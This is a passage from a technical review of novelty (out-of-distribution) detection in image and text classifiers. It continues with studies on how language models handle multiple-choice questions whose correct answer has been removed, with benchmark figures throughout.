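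The lowest FPR@95, the share of known pictures wrongly flagged when a detector catches 95% of the novel ones, was 38%. It came from using the energy score with CLIP's image network, a combination that had an AUROC of 87.5%. With ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet, the four scores tested had AUROCs between 48% and 65%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

"Novel" here means missing from the list of six. Frogs and trucks were almost certainly among the captioned pictures CLIP learned from, and only the small classifier on top of it was trained without them. The result is therefore better evidence about detecting an unlisted animal that is common on the web than about detecting an insect nobody has photographed.

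Data errors can distort a benchmark in either direction. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a leak in which the supposedly held-out class stays in the training data. Conversely, a "novel" collection can contain known objects. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) note in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that several standard collections include pictures of ImageNet classes, so a detector that correctly accepts one of these pictures as known is scored as wrong.

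### Far and near novelty

For an animal classifier that knows some dog breeds, an unlisted breed is near novelty and handwritten digits are far novelty. In the theorems, the distinction depended on a measured distance, but benchmark designers mostly label a collection near or far by judgement.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested one large classifier, EVA02-L, on 14 existing collections and a new one of their own. For each collection, they reported the result of whichever of 21 detectors did best. These results slightly overstate how well detection would work in practice, where a detector has to be chosen before the novel inputs arrive.

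| Novel images | Share accepted, with 95% of known images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO (individually checked images of unlisted classes) | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The last row is an extreme case of near novelty. The original ImageNet labellers had put each of these 655 pictures into one of the 1,000 classes, but later checking found that none of the pictures belonged to any of them. For example, they had labelled a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, as an "electric ray". Because a person had once mistaken every picture for a listed class, the collection is at the hard end of the range and doesn't represent a typical stream of novel inputs.

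Similarity can also make novel inputs easier to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compares foreign marks that look like the part of the image a classifier relies on with marks that do not. A nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 83.7% on ink marks that resembled that part and 62.1% on ink marks that did not. This may be because a network responds only weakly to marks that look different from the regions it has learned to use.

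### Early results and what happened to them

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 showed known ImageNet classes and 15,000 came from 360 categories that ImageNet had since dropped. The other 15,000 were "fooling" images, artificial pictures that people cannot recognise but that networks label with near certainty. OpenMax got an *F-measure* of 0.595 and the 1-vs-set machine got 0.407. With C known images classified correctly, M known images classified wrongly and N novel images accepted, the measure is

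F = 2C / (2C + M + N).

The gap overstates OpenMax's advantage because the 1-vs-set machine is a weak baseline. The underlying network, AlexNet, classified about 57% of the known images correctly, so it would have scored about 0.53 by this formula if it had rejected nothing. The 1-vs-set machine scored lower than that. A fairer comparison is with the top softmax probability at its best threshold. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than this method, or 4.3% of the test.

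In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, among others, found that density models can assign higher probability to unrelated images than to the kind they were trained on. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reproduces figures for a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of house numbers as the novel data, the model's likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.091. This means that when one image was drawn from each set, the house number looked more normal than the CIFAR-10 photograph about 91% of the time. Reversing the score would not help in general, because the same score had an AUROC of 0.814 with celebrity faces as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data.

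In 2022 Sagar Vaze and colleagues reported that classifiers with higher accuracy on their known classes also tended to be better at open-set recognition. This suggested that ordinary progress in classification would by itself improve novelty detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, objected that the earlier studies had compared networks of different designs and sizes. They tested 21 detectors on eight collections of novel inputs, using 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, that differed only in their training method.

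Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard version of the network, which classifies 76% of ImageNet images correctly. Most versions below that level had trained on deliberately distorted images. Above it, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose, but the correlation was only −0.08, which suggests that accuracy simply stops predicting detection. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to training methods that blend images. These methods raise accuracy but compress the network's features and scores into a narrower range, where known and novel inputs overlap more.

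Of the networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, the least accurate, ResNet-50, accepted 80% of their novel images, and the most accurate, EVA02-L, accepted 65%. But EVA02-L is also twelve times larger and was trained on far more images, so its accuracy may not be why it detects novelty better.

### The objection of Li and colleagues

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no refinement of the scores can fix detectors built on an ordinary classifier. Softmax and energy scores measure how sure the classifier is among the listed classes, and distance scores measure how unusual the network's features are, but a designer wants to know whether the input came from outside the list. The scores work at all because inputs from outside the list often do make the classifier unsure or produce unusual features. In their experiments,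 the researchers look for cases where this doesn't hold.

In their simplest case, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test pictures correctly. When they added pictures of dogs to the test, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, because nothing in the training had required it to tell the two apart. A person would find the task easy, so the difficulty comes from what the network learned, not from the pictures.

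A larger experiment used four networks trained on ImageNet to estimate how much error no distance score could remove. The researchers trained a simple classifier, which they call an *oracle*, directly on the features of both known and novel images, an advantage no real designer has. If the oracle gets an AUROC of only 0.90 on fresh images, they count the missing 0.10 as unavoidable error. The oracle did fall short of a perfect AUROC on the harder collections. Because it draws only flat boundaries, a method that drew curved ones might separate some of the remaining images, so the shortfall is not a proven minimum.

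Detectors made a second kind of error even when the features contained the information needed to identify novel inputs. The Mahalanobis distance counts every feature, including the many that are irrelevant to the novelty in question. When Li and colleagues restricted the detector to the 32 to 256 feature directions that worked best for a given novel collection, its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of unlisted objects made the detector worse on textures and plants, so a designer who does not know what novel inputs will appear cannot choose the right directions in advance.

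Scores based on uncertainty mistook known images for novel ones and novel images for known ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several listed objects, and a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues got an AUROC of only about 0.6 when they tried to tell these known photographs from novel ones. The networks were as confident on pictures of striped textures as on known images, and every uncertainty score did about as well as chance on them. Across 14 networks and three novel collections, at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the top softmax probability accepted 66.5% of novel images and the energy score accepted more than 60%.

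Benchmark experiments found similar failures on language tasks. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a collection drawn from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so its pairs are out-of-distribution without being novel. Accepting them is usually right, which makes this result weak evidence of failure. The model also accepted 83% to 88% of the pairs in another collection, which matches questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

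### Why the usual repairs fall short

Combining two scores helps only if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a distance score to the top softmax probability, which improved detection of textures for some networks but brought no clear gain on plants or other unlisted objects. Neither score helps when the network maps a dog to the same features as a cat.

Training on sample outliers improved detection on most of their novel collections, though not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outliers. It also made the networks unsure about known objects in unfamiliar styles or with added noise, and their accuracy on such pictures fell by more than ten points. *AOE* (2026) shows how narrow the benefit can be. With 100 known classes, the standard form of outlier training got an AUROC of 99.9% on novel images from Tiny ImageNet and 76.7% on those from CIFAR-10. Li and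 colleagues drew their training outliers from a collection related to Tiny ImageNet, and if *AOE* did the same, the first figure mostly measures whether the network recognises that source.

A catch-all class also works poorly on novel inputs that don't resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

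Some researchers prefer to measure the network's uncertainty about its parameters, for example by training several networks and checking whether they agree. This uncertainty shrinks with more training data. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, novelty detection got worse as the training set grew, just as the coin system became more certain of a wrong answer with more tosses.

Larger models did reduce the error, though slowly. On the harder unlisted objects, even the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on a huge collection of web images, still had more than 5% error that the oracle could not remove. Some of the apparent progress came from training on ImageNet-21k, the larger set from which the popular ImageNet-OOD collection takes its images. Scores on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks trained this way. One of them, EVA02-L, missed only 18.8% of the ImageNet-OOD images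 in the tests of Rozumnyi and colleagues.

Li and colleagues also show that a perfect density model need not be the best detector. Suppose known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with the correct model of the known data ranks inputs as more novel the farther they are from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.855. A detector that wrongly centres the known data on a very large negative number ranks larger inputs as more novel, and its AUROC is 0.921. The second detector scores higher because the novel inputs happen to be centred to the right of the known ones, and its AUROC would be 0.079 if they were centred on −2.

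The experiments establish that these scores have errors that more known data cannot remove, which agrees with the theorem about overlapping sources. The scores are still better than chance. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector that accepts 66.5% of novel images catches the other 33.5%, while one that ignored its input would catch 5%. Li and colleagues recommend extensive pre-training over many classes to anyone who must use such a detector.

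### Large pre-trained models in 2026

The strongest practical case for simple scores comes from networks with that kind of pre-training. Barkley and colleagues used DINOv3, a family of networks trained on unlabelled images, without changing it. They measured how far each new image's features lay from the average of the known images, without using class labels. With 200 ImageNet classes as the known data and NINCO as the novel data, the AUROC was 0.700 for the small version, 0.800 for the medium one and 0.908 for the large one.

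They compared the simple distance with their own more elaborate detector, built on a diffusion model. Averaged over two hard collections, the gap between the two detectors' scores was 0.093 with the small network and 0.005 with the large one. A similar trend appeared in text. On CLINC150, a benchmark of requests to a digital assistant that includes some the assistant cannot handle, the simple distance scored 0.791 with the older language model BERT and 0.903 with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.

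Barkley and colleagues' results suggest where Li's argument applies, though their paper does not address it directly. In Li's example, the network grouped dogs with cats because it had learned only to sort images into three listed classes. DINOv3 learned from a wide range of images without a list of classes, so it probably separates dogs from cats whether or not a designer later lists them. Li's argument still applies to any distinction that the pre-training did not teach.

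Novel images that resemble known classes remain hard to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers on Fi-ImageNet-1k, and the best, a version of DINOv3 with 6.7 billion parameters, still accepted 64.4% of the novel images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight models that compare images with written names. Using only the 1,000 class names, these models accepted an average of 78% of the novel images as known. Adding 5,000 names from a dictionary reduced this to 75%. Adding 20 close relatives of each class, such as similar breeds or instruments, suggested by a language model, reduced it to 59%. Supplying the correct names of the novel objects, which no designer could do in practice, reduced it to 14%. The models could therefore distinguish most of the novel objects from the known classes, but lacked the right names to compare them with. Extra names worked better when they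 were close to the known classes, but even nearly 20,000 such names left more than half of the novel images undetected.

Detectors that work on photographs and text may not work in other fields. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, in 264 combinations of data and model. These models output a number instead of choosing from a list, but they can also receive unfamiliar inputs. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531. Even classifiers trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar materials averaged only 0.543, so the models' features probably contained little information that could distinguish unfamiliar materials from familiar ones.

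### Tuning a detector on the test

Many detectors have settings that researchers can adjust using novel images from a benchmark. Careful researchers tune on half of these images and test on the other half. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show that this precaution is not enough, because both halves come from the same collection and a detector can learn to recognise the collection. If the novel images are all plants, the detector might learn to treat anything near the class "daisy" as novel. It would then pass the test but be useless for detecting animals missing from its class list.

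Lee and Kang ran each detector twice, fitting it once on part of the collection they would test it on and once only on other collections. The averages below cover 11 networks for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| What they fitted | ImageNet AUROC, same collection | ImageNet AUROC, other collections | CIFAR-100 AUROC, same collection | CIFAR-100 AUROC, other collections |
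|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Weights on 13 summary measurements | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights on all the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the detector with the best score did worse than one with no fitting when the type of novelty changed. Li and colleagues found the same problem with the choice of directions. Lee and Kang found that choosing a single constant on a dataset set aside for that purpose did not inflate results on either benchmark.

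### When novel inputs are rare

The AUROC and FPR@95 do not depend on how many of the test inputs are novel. The usefulness of an alarm does. If a share π of inputs is novel, and a detector catches a share d of them while flagging a share f of known inputs, the share of its alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a detector flags 90% of novel inputs and 5% of known ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is novel. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 novel ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 known ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are for novel inputs.

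| Share of inputs that are novel | Correct alarms per 100,000 inputs | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

In Bendale and Boult's test, 37.5% of the images were novel, which is close to the top of this table. A camera in a well-studied park might be close to the bottom. At the standard benchmark threshold, which allows 5% false alarms, even a detector that caught all 100 novel inputs there would be right in only 2% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, or about one known input in 1,100. The standard threshold is therefore far too loose when novel inputs are rare.

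*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several detectors. The combination's false alarm rate is more than nine times higher. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms are correct, compared with 13% of the combination's.

Whether a low figure is acceptable depends on how alarms are used. In the example, an alarm raises the chance that an input is novel from 0.1% to 1.8%. An ecologist looking for unlisted species might find this very useful, because they would have to check about 57 flagged photographs for each find instead of 1,000 unsorted ones. The same detector would probably be unacceptable in a car that braked at every alarm, because the car would brake for one input in 20.

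*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports false alarm rates for software that detects unusual events in surveillance video. The threshold was set to catch 90% of unusual frames, and the video ran at ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. The median detector gave about 26,000 false alarms an hour on the kind of footage it had trained on. On footage from other datasets, the median was about 32,500, almost the same as flagging 90% of frames at random. Grouping consecutive flagged frames into one alarm would lower these counts, but the median detector would still flag most of the footage.

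### Errors outside the score

The usual measures, AUROC and FPR@95, can also miss a failure completely, as when a self-driving car's detector treats unlisted objects as background. If a scene contains ten unlisted objects and the system draws boxes around two of them and correctly flags both, its AUROC on the boxes can be perfect even though it ignored the other eight. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticizes both measures for this and proposes counting the objects the system never found.

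Detection speed also matters when inputs arrive in a stream. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) measures how long detectors take to detect a change, and finds that for complex changes the detector with the best AUROC may be slow to cross its alarm threshold.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) count mistakes among the known classes, which the AUROC for novelty ignores, as well as missed novelties and false alarms. They remove the least certain inputs step by step and measure how quickly accuracy on the rest improves, on a scale where 0 is no better than removing inputs at random and 1 is perfect. On questions from Yahoo Answers, with some topics left out of the known classes, an uncertainty score based on both the quality of the text and its position among the known topics got 0.79, while one based only on the quality of the text got 0.17.

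This comes closer to practice, but it counts a removed input as dealt with. In use, someone has to review that input, and a reviewer who finds 56 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss every alarm. Benchmark experiments do not measure this effect because they end once the detector has produced its scores.

Experimenters also choose the novel inputs in a benchmark. NINCO, the texture pictures and the mislabelled fish are all things that somebody thought to collect and could name. Rozumnyi and colleagues discarded 980 of the 2,597 pictures they examined because their annotators could not agree on a label or could not make out what was there. This was reasonable because a benchmark needs correct answers, but a working system would have had to handle those pictures too.

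## Experiments that remove the right answer from a language model's options

The novel pictures in image benchmarks usually differ from the known ones in other ways too. Multiple-choice questions give an experimenter more control, because deleting the right answer makes the question a novel input without changing its wording. If a model picked the right answer before the deletion and picks a wrong one afterwards, the question was probably not too hard for it.

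### Three ways to take the answer away

Suppose a multiple-choice question is "What is 17 + 26?" and the options are 36, 41, 43 and 53. An experimenter can replace 43 with "none of the above", which becomes the correct choice, or delete 43 and allow the model to abstain. If they delete 43 and offer neither alternative, the model can avoid a wrong answer only by breaking the format, for example by writing 43 or by writing that neither the list nor the question makes sense.

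Results from these versions are not interchangeable. When "none of the above" is an option, the list still contains a right answer, and a model can reach it by eliminating the others. An abstention is harder to interpret, because the model may have found that no option is right or may be unable to tell which one is. If the prompt allows neither response, a model can reject the list only by disobeying the instruction to choose from it.

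### "None of the above" as the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open), took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. Six models answered the original and altered versions, reasoning step by step.

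| Model | Original questions | With "None of the other answers" | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

With so few questions, the individual figures are rough. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned about the patient would do equally well on both versions, and read the drop as a sign of pattern matching. But a model could reason well about the patient and still be reluctant to pick a catch-all option.

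*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that models are reluctant to choose a catch-all answer. It tested newer models on about 3,150 medical questions, each in seven forms. GPT-5-mini averaged 87.8% on six of the forms and 64.1% on the one where "None of the provided options" was right. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 86.5% to 55.2%. No other change hurt accuracy as much. The researchers then hid the questions and showed the models only the options. GPT-5-mini still found the right answer 45.8% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. When the catch-all was right, the model chose it 5.4% of the time. Because the model had no question to judge the options against, that figure mostly reflects a general tendency to avoid the catch-all.

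Models that avoid choosing "None of the above" would lose few marks on ordinary exams. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found an option of this kind in only 352 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects. They also tested 28 models on MMLU questions with "None of the above" added, either as a wrong option or as the right answer. It made little difference as a wrong option. When it was the right answer, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 90.1% to 60.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The large drop therefore comes from having to choose the option rather than from its presence.

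### No way out

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two answer options, both wrong, and told them to respond only with A or B. For 0 + 0, the options were 1 and 4. A model got credit for objecting or for giving the true sum.

When one of the two options was right, GPT-4o chose it every time. When both were wrong, it never objected, and a warning that the answer might be missing raised its rate of objecting only to 0.9%. The same warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 0.1% to 99%. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku kept choosing even when the options were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". Another prompt told models to pick an option whether or not it was correct. A model that rarely objected to that prompt is hard to fault, because it did what the user asked.

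Góral and colleagues conclude that training a model to be helpful can weaken its ability to reject a bad question. Without any hint, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B, which had no such training, objected to 99% of the sums, and the version trained on human preferences objected to 16%. DeepSeekMath-7B only partly fits this pattern. Its base version objected to 92%, its instruction-trained version to 12%, and its preference-trained version to all of them. A base model may also write out the sum because it has never learned to obey "respond solely with A or B", and the scoring counts that as good judgement. The wording of the prompt also matters a lot. Llama 3.1 405B objected to 42.5% of the sums under the original wording and to 80.2% on average over six wordings.

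### Abstaining on mathematics questions

Kim and Jung (2026) ran the most careful test of the abstain option in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They used mathematics questions with ten options each, from a harder successor to MMLU. Deleting the labelled answer doesn't always leave only wrong options. For example, one question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and its labelled answer is 1:04, but 15:60 is also an option. They removed 119 of 1,237 questions because the label was wrong or another option could be right, which left 1,118.

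Each model answered every original question three times. It then saw the question with the right option deleted and could choose one of the other nine or answer "ABSTAIN". The prompt set the score at 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It included the instruction "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN."

| Model | Right, with the answer listed | Abstained, with the answer deleted | Chose a wrong option on reliably solved questions |
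|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

The last column shows that most of the failures were on problems the models could solve. A model that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong option out of ignorance, which isn't evidence of whether it rejects lists without the right answer. Kim and Jung therefore repeated the count using only the questions each model had answered correctly all three times. GPT-5 had 1,080 of these, and its rate of wrong choices dropped only from 11.6% to 10.2%. Claude Sonnet 5's dropped from 20.7% to 19.4%.

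Two of GPT-5-mini's replies show how this happens. One question asks for the sum of an infinite series. With the right option deleted, the model still calculated the sum as about 1.58198, then wrote that the closest choice was 1.618 and picked it. Another question has the answer 3. The model wrote that 3 was not among the choices, recalled a related problem whose answer is 6, and concluded that the intended answer must be 6. Guessing what the examiner meant might be sensible in an exam with a misprint, but here the prompt had told the model what to do instead.

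Kim and Jung varied the size of the penalty and the wording of the instruction. The table gives the share of reliably solved questions on which each model chose a wrong option. The first three columns use the full instruction about none of the choices being correct, and the last two use a penalty of 1.

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" |
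|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% | 65.0% |

Quadrupling the penalty had almost no effect, but all the penalties were small relative to the reward. By the reasoning of Chow's rule, a model should answer whenever the probability that its choice is right exceeds w/(4 + w), where w is the penalty. For penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, the break-even probabilities are 11%, 20% and 33%, so a model that is fairly sure the examiner meant 6 should answer 6 under all three. Raising the break-even probability to 90% would take a penalty of 36, far larger than any Kim and Jung tried. Their result shows that small penalties don't help, but not whether large ones would.

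The instruction had a much larger effect. Telling a model to abstain if unsure was little better than stating the scoring rule, and for GPT-4.1-mini it was worse. This makes sense if the model is sure of the sum once it has worked out 1.58198, because then the instruction that applies is the one about the list.

### Abstaining on questions about the Arctic

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, built 194 questions from findings in Arctic research papers. Each question had the right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". In a paired version, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one. Eight models answered each version three times at a high reasoning setting.

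| Model | Right, with the answer listed (approximate) | Abstained, with the answer listed | Abstained, with the answer missing | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
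| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Wilcox and colleagues do not list the first column of figures, which can be calculated from the overall accuracy and abstention rates they report. Abstention rose by an average of 5.05 points. Only the rises for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 remained statistically significant after a correction for testing eight models.

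The abstention rate on questions with the right answer missing would, by itself, have been a very misleading measure of a model's ability to reject bad lists. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 51% of those questions, but also on 48.5% of the questions that had a right answer. ChatGPT Astra's caution did improve its accuracy. It answered only 37% of the questions with a right option, but about nine in ten of those answers were correct.

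The questions are a weak point because language models wrote them, other automated checks approved them, and no Arctic scientist reviewed a sample. If some of the options marked wrong are defensible, some of the answers counted as errors are too.

### Why mathematics and Arctic science give such different results

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 5. It abstained on 79.3% of the mathematics questions whose options did not include the right answer, but deleting the right answer from the Arctic questions barely changed its behaviour. A likely explanation is that a model can work out a mathematical answer without looking at the options and then compare it with the list. It cannot derive the finding of a particular field study that way, so unless it has memorised the finding, it can only judge which option sounds most plausible, whether or not the right answer is listed.

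If this is right, the same model under the same instructions should do worse outside mathematics. Kim and Jung tested this on 340 questions from many subjects. GPT-5-mini got 94.0% right when the answer was listed, close to its accuracy in mathematics, but abstained on only 53.5% when the answer was removed. On questions it reliably solved, it then chose a wrong option 42.2% of the time, against 12.8% in mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the figures were 32.7% and 8.6%. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets of questions also differ in size and in the number of options left, which was three here and nine in mathematics.

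Tam and colleagues' results by subject show the same pattern. When "None of the above" became the right answer, average accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high-school mathematics, compared with 61% in questions on human ageing and 66% in business ethics. (The paper's abstract gives 15% for mathematics and 48% for business ethics, but the drop is still smaller in mathematics.) Part of the gap may arise because, in business ethics, an option left on the list may be partly right. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by using GPT-4o to pick out the questions with a single exact answer, but its judgements matched people's on only 72% of a sample.

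A model that can work out the right answer may still fail to reject a list of options that omits it. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) checked both the working and the final choice on 300 school-level word problems where "Something else" was the right option. GPT-4o chose it 97.7% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose it 16.7% of the time, although its working was correct in 80% of its replies. Gemma 7B chose it 2% of the time. Some of the weaker models recalculated until they reached one of the listed numbers.

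The explanation also does not account for the large differences between models on the Arctic questions before the right answer was removed. The rates range from 0% to 63% and seem to reflect how readily each model abstains in general.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

Ignorance cannot fully explain the Arctic results either. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol picked the right answer about 58% of the time when it was among the options. Allowing for lucky guesses among four options, the model must have recognised the answer to roughly 43% of the questions. Yet when the right answer was removed, its abstention rate rose by only 1.9 points.

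Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, proposed that a model ranks the options and picks the top one without establishing that it is right, which would make its choice much like a classifier's softmax. They took questions that a model answered correctly in every possible order of the options, excluding those that tested reasoning, such as mathematics, and turned each option into a true-or-false question. GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the right answers but rejected only 73.0% of the wrong ones. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97.2% and 41.7%. When meaningless symbols replaced the right answer and the prompt allowed "no answer", GPT-4o gave that reply to 59.5% of the questions.

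Some models may fail the true-or-false test because they tend to say yes. Song and colleagues saw this tendency in Gemma 7B, which called 98% of right answers true but only 10% of wrong answers false. The "no answer" test doesn't have this problem, and GPT-4o still failed it two times in five on questions it had answered reliably.

The account doesn't cover every failure. GPT-5-mini wrote that 3 was not among the choices and then chose 6. Better detection of missing answers would not fix that case, because the model had already found that the list was wrong, but a clearer instruction might.

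### Confidence and abstention

A language model might abstain when its confidence in its best option falls below a threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 four-option factual questions. They first recorded the probability a model gave its chosen answer. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining and a prompt warning that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them had one.

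GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% of all questions and wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Its confidence in the earlier run predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

To test whether confidence was a cause of abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% when they lowered confidence to 7.0% when they raised it.

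A confidence threshold helps with missing answers only if the model's confidence drops when the right answer is removed. Tam and colleagues found that replacing the right answer with "None of the above" lowered GPT-4o mini's probability for its chosen option by only about three points on average. In GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues found that a ten-point drop in confidence went with a rise of about 12 points in abstention. At that rate, a three-point drop would raise abstention by about four points, which is close to the average rise in the Arctic study. The studies used different models and measured confidence differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that abstention rose so little because the model remains nearly as confident in the next-best option as it was in the right one.

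### Whether reasoning helps

Writing out the reasoning first helps language models on questions whose right answer has been removed. The two reasoning models that Bedi and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. In Kim and Jung's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option on 13.6% of reliably solved questions when it could reason first and on 69.5% when it had to answer immediately. The same restriction made almost no difference for GPT-5-mini, probably because it reasons internally regardless of the prompt.

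Training a model to reason may make it less likely to abstain when it should. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models from six families with versions trained only to follow instructions. The questions had no answer options, and many were unanswerable, such as word problems missing a necessary number. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, even when told that information might be missing. They usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their written reasoning, then kept reasoning.

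These findings are compatible. Reasoning helps when the correct option is missing from a mathematics question, because it gives the model its own answer to compare with the list. If the question itself lacks a number needed to solve it, there is no answer to find, and a model that has learned to keep working until it produces one will tend to make something up. Tsvilodub and colleagues retrained several small models with a reward that penalises reasoning past the point where the model has settled whether anything is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer the answerable questions.

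### The wording of the catch-all and training on it

Tam and colleagues tried four phrasings of the catch-all option on questions where it was the right answer. The table shows each model's accuracy.

| Phrasing | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer not found" | 13.4% | 22.4% | 37.6% |
| "No valid options" | 21.6% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| "None of the options given is correct" | 25.6% | 35.8% | 49.4% |
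| "None of the above" | 32.3% | 31.7% | 47.6% |

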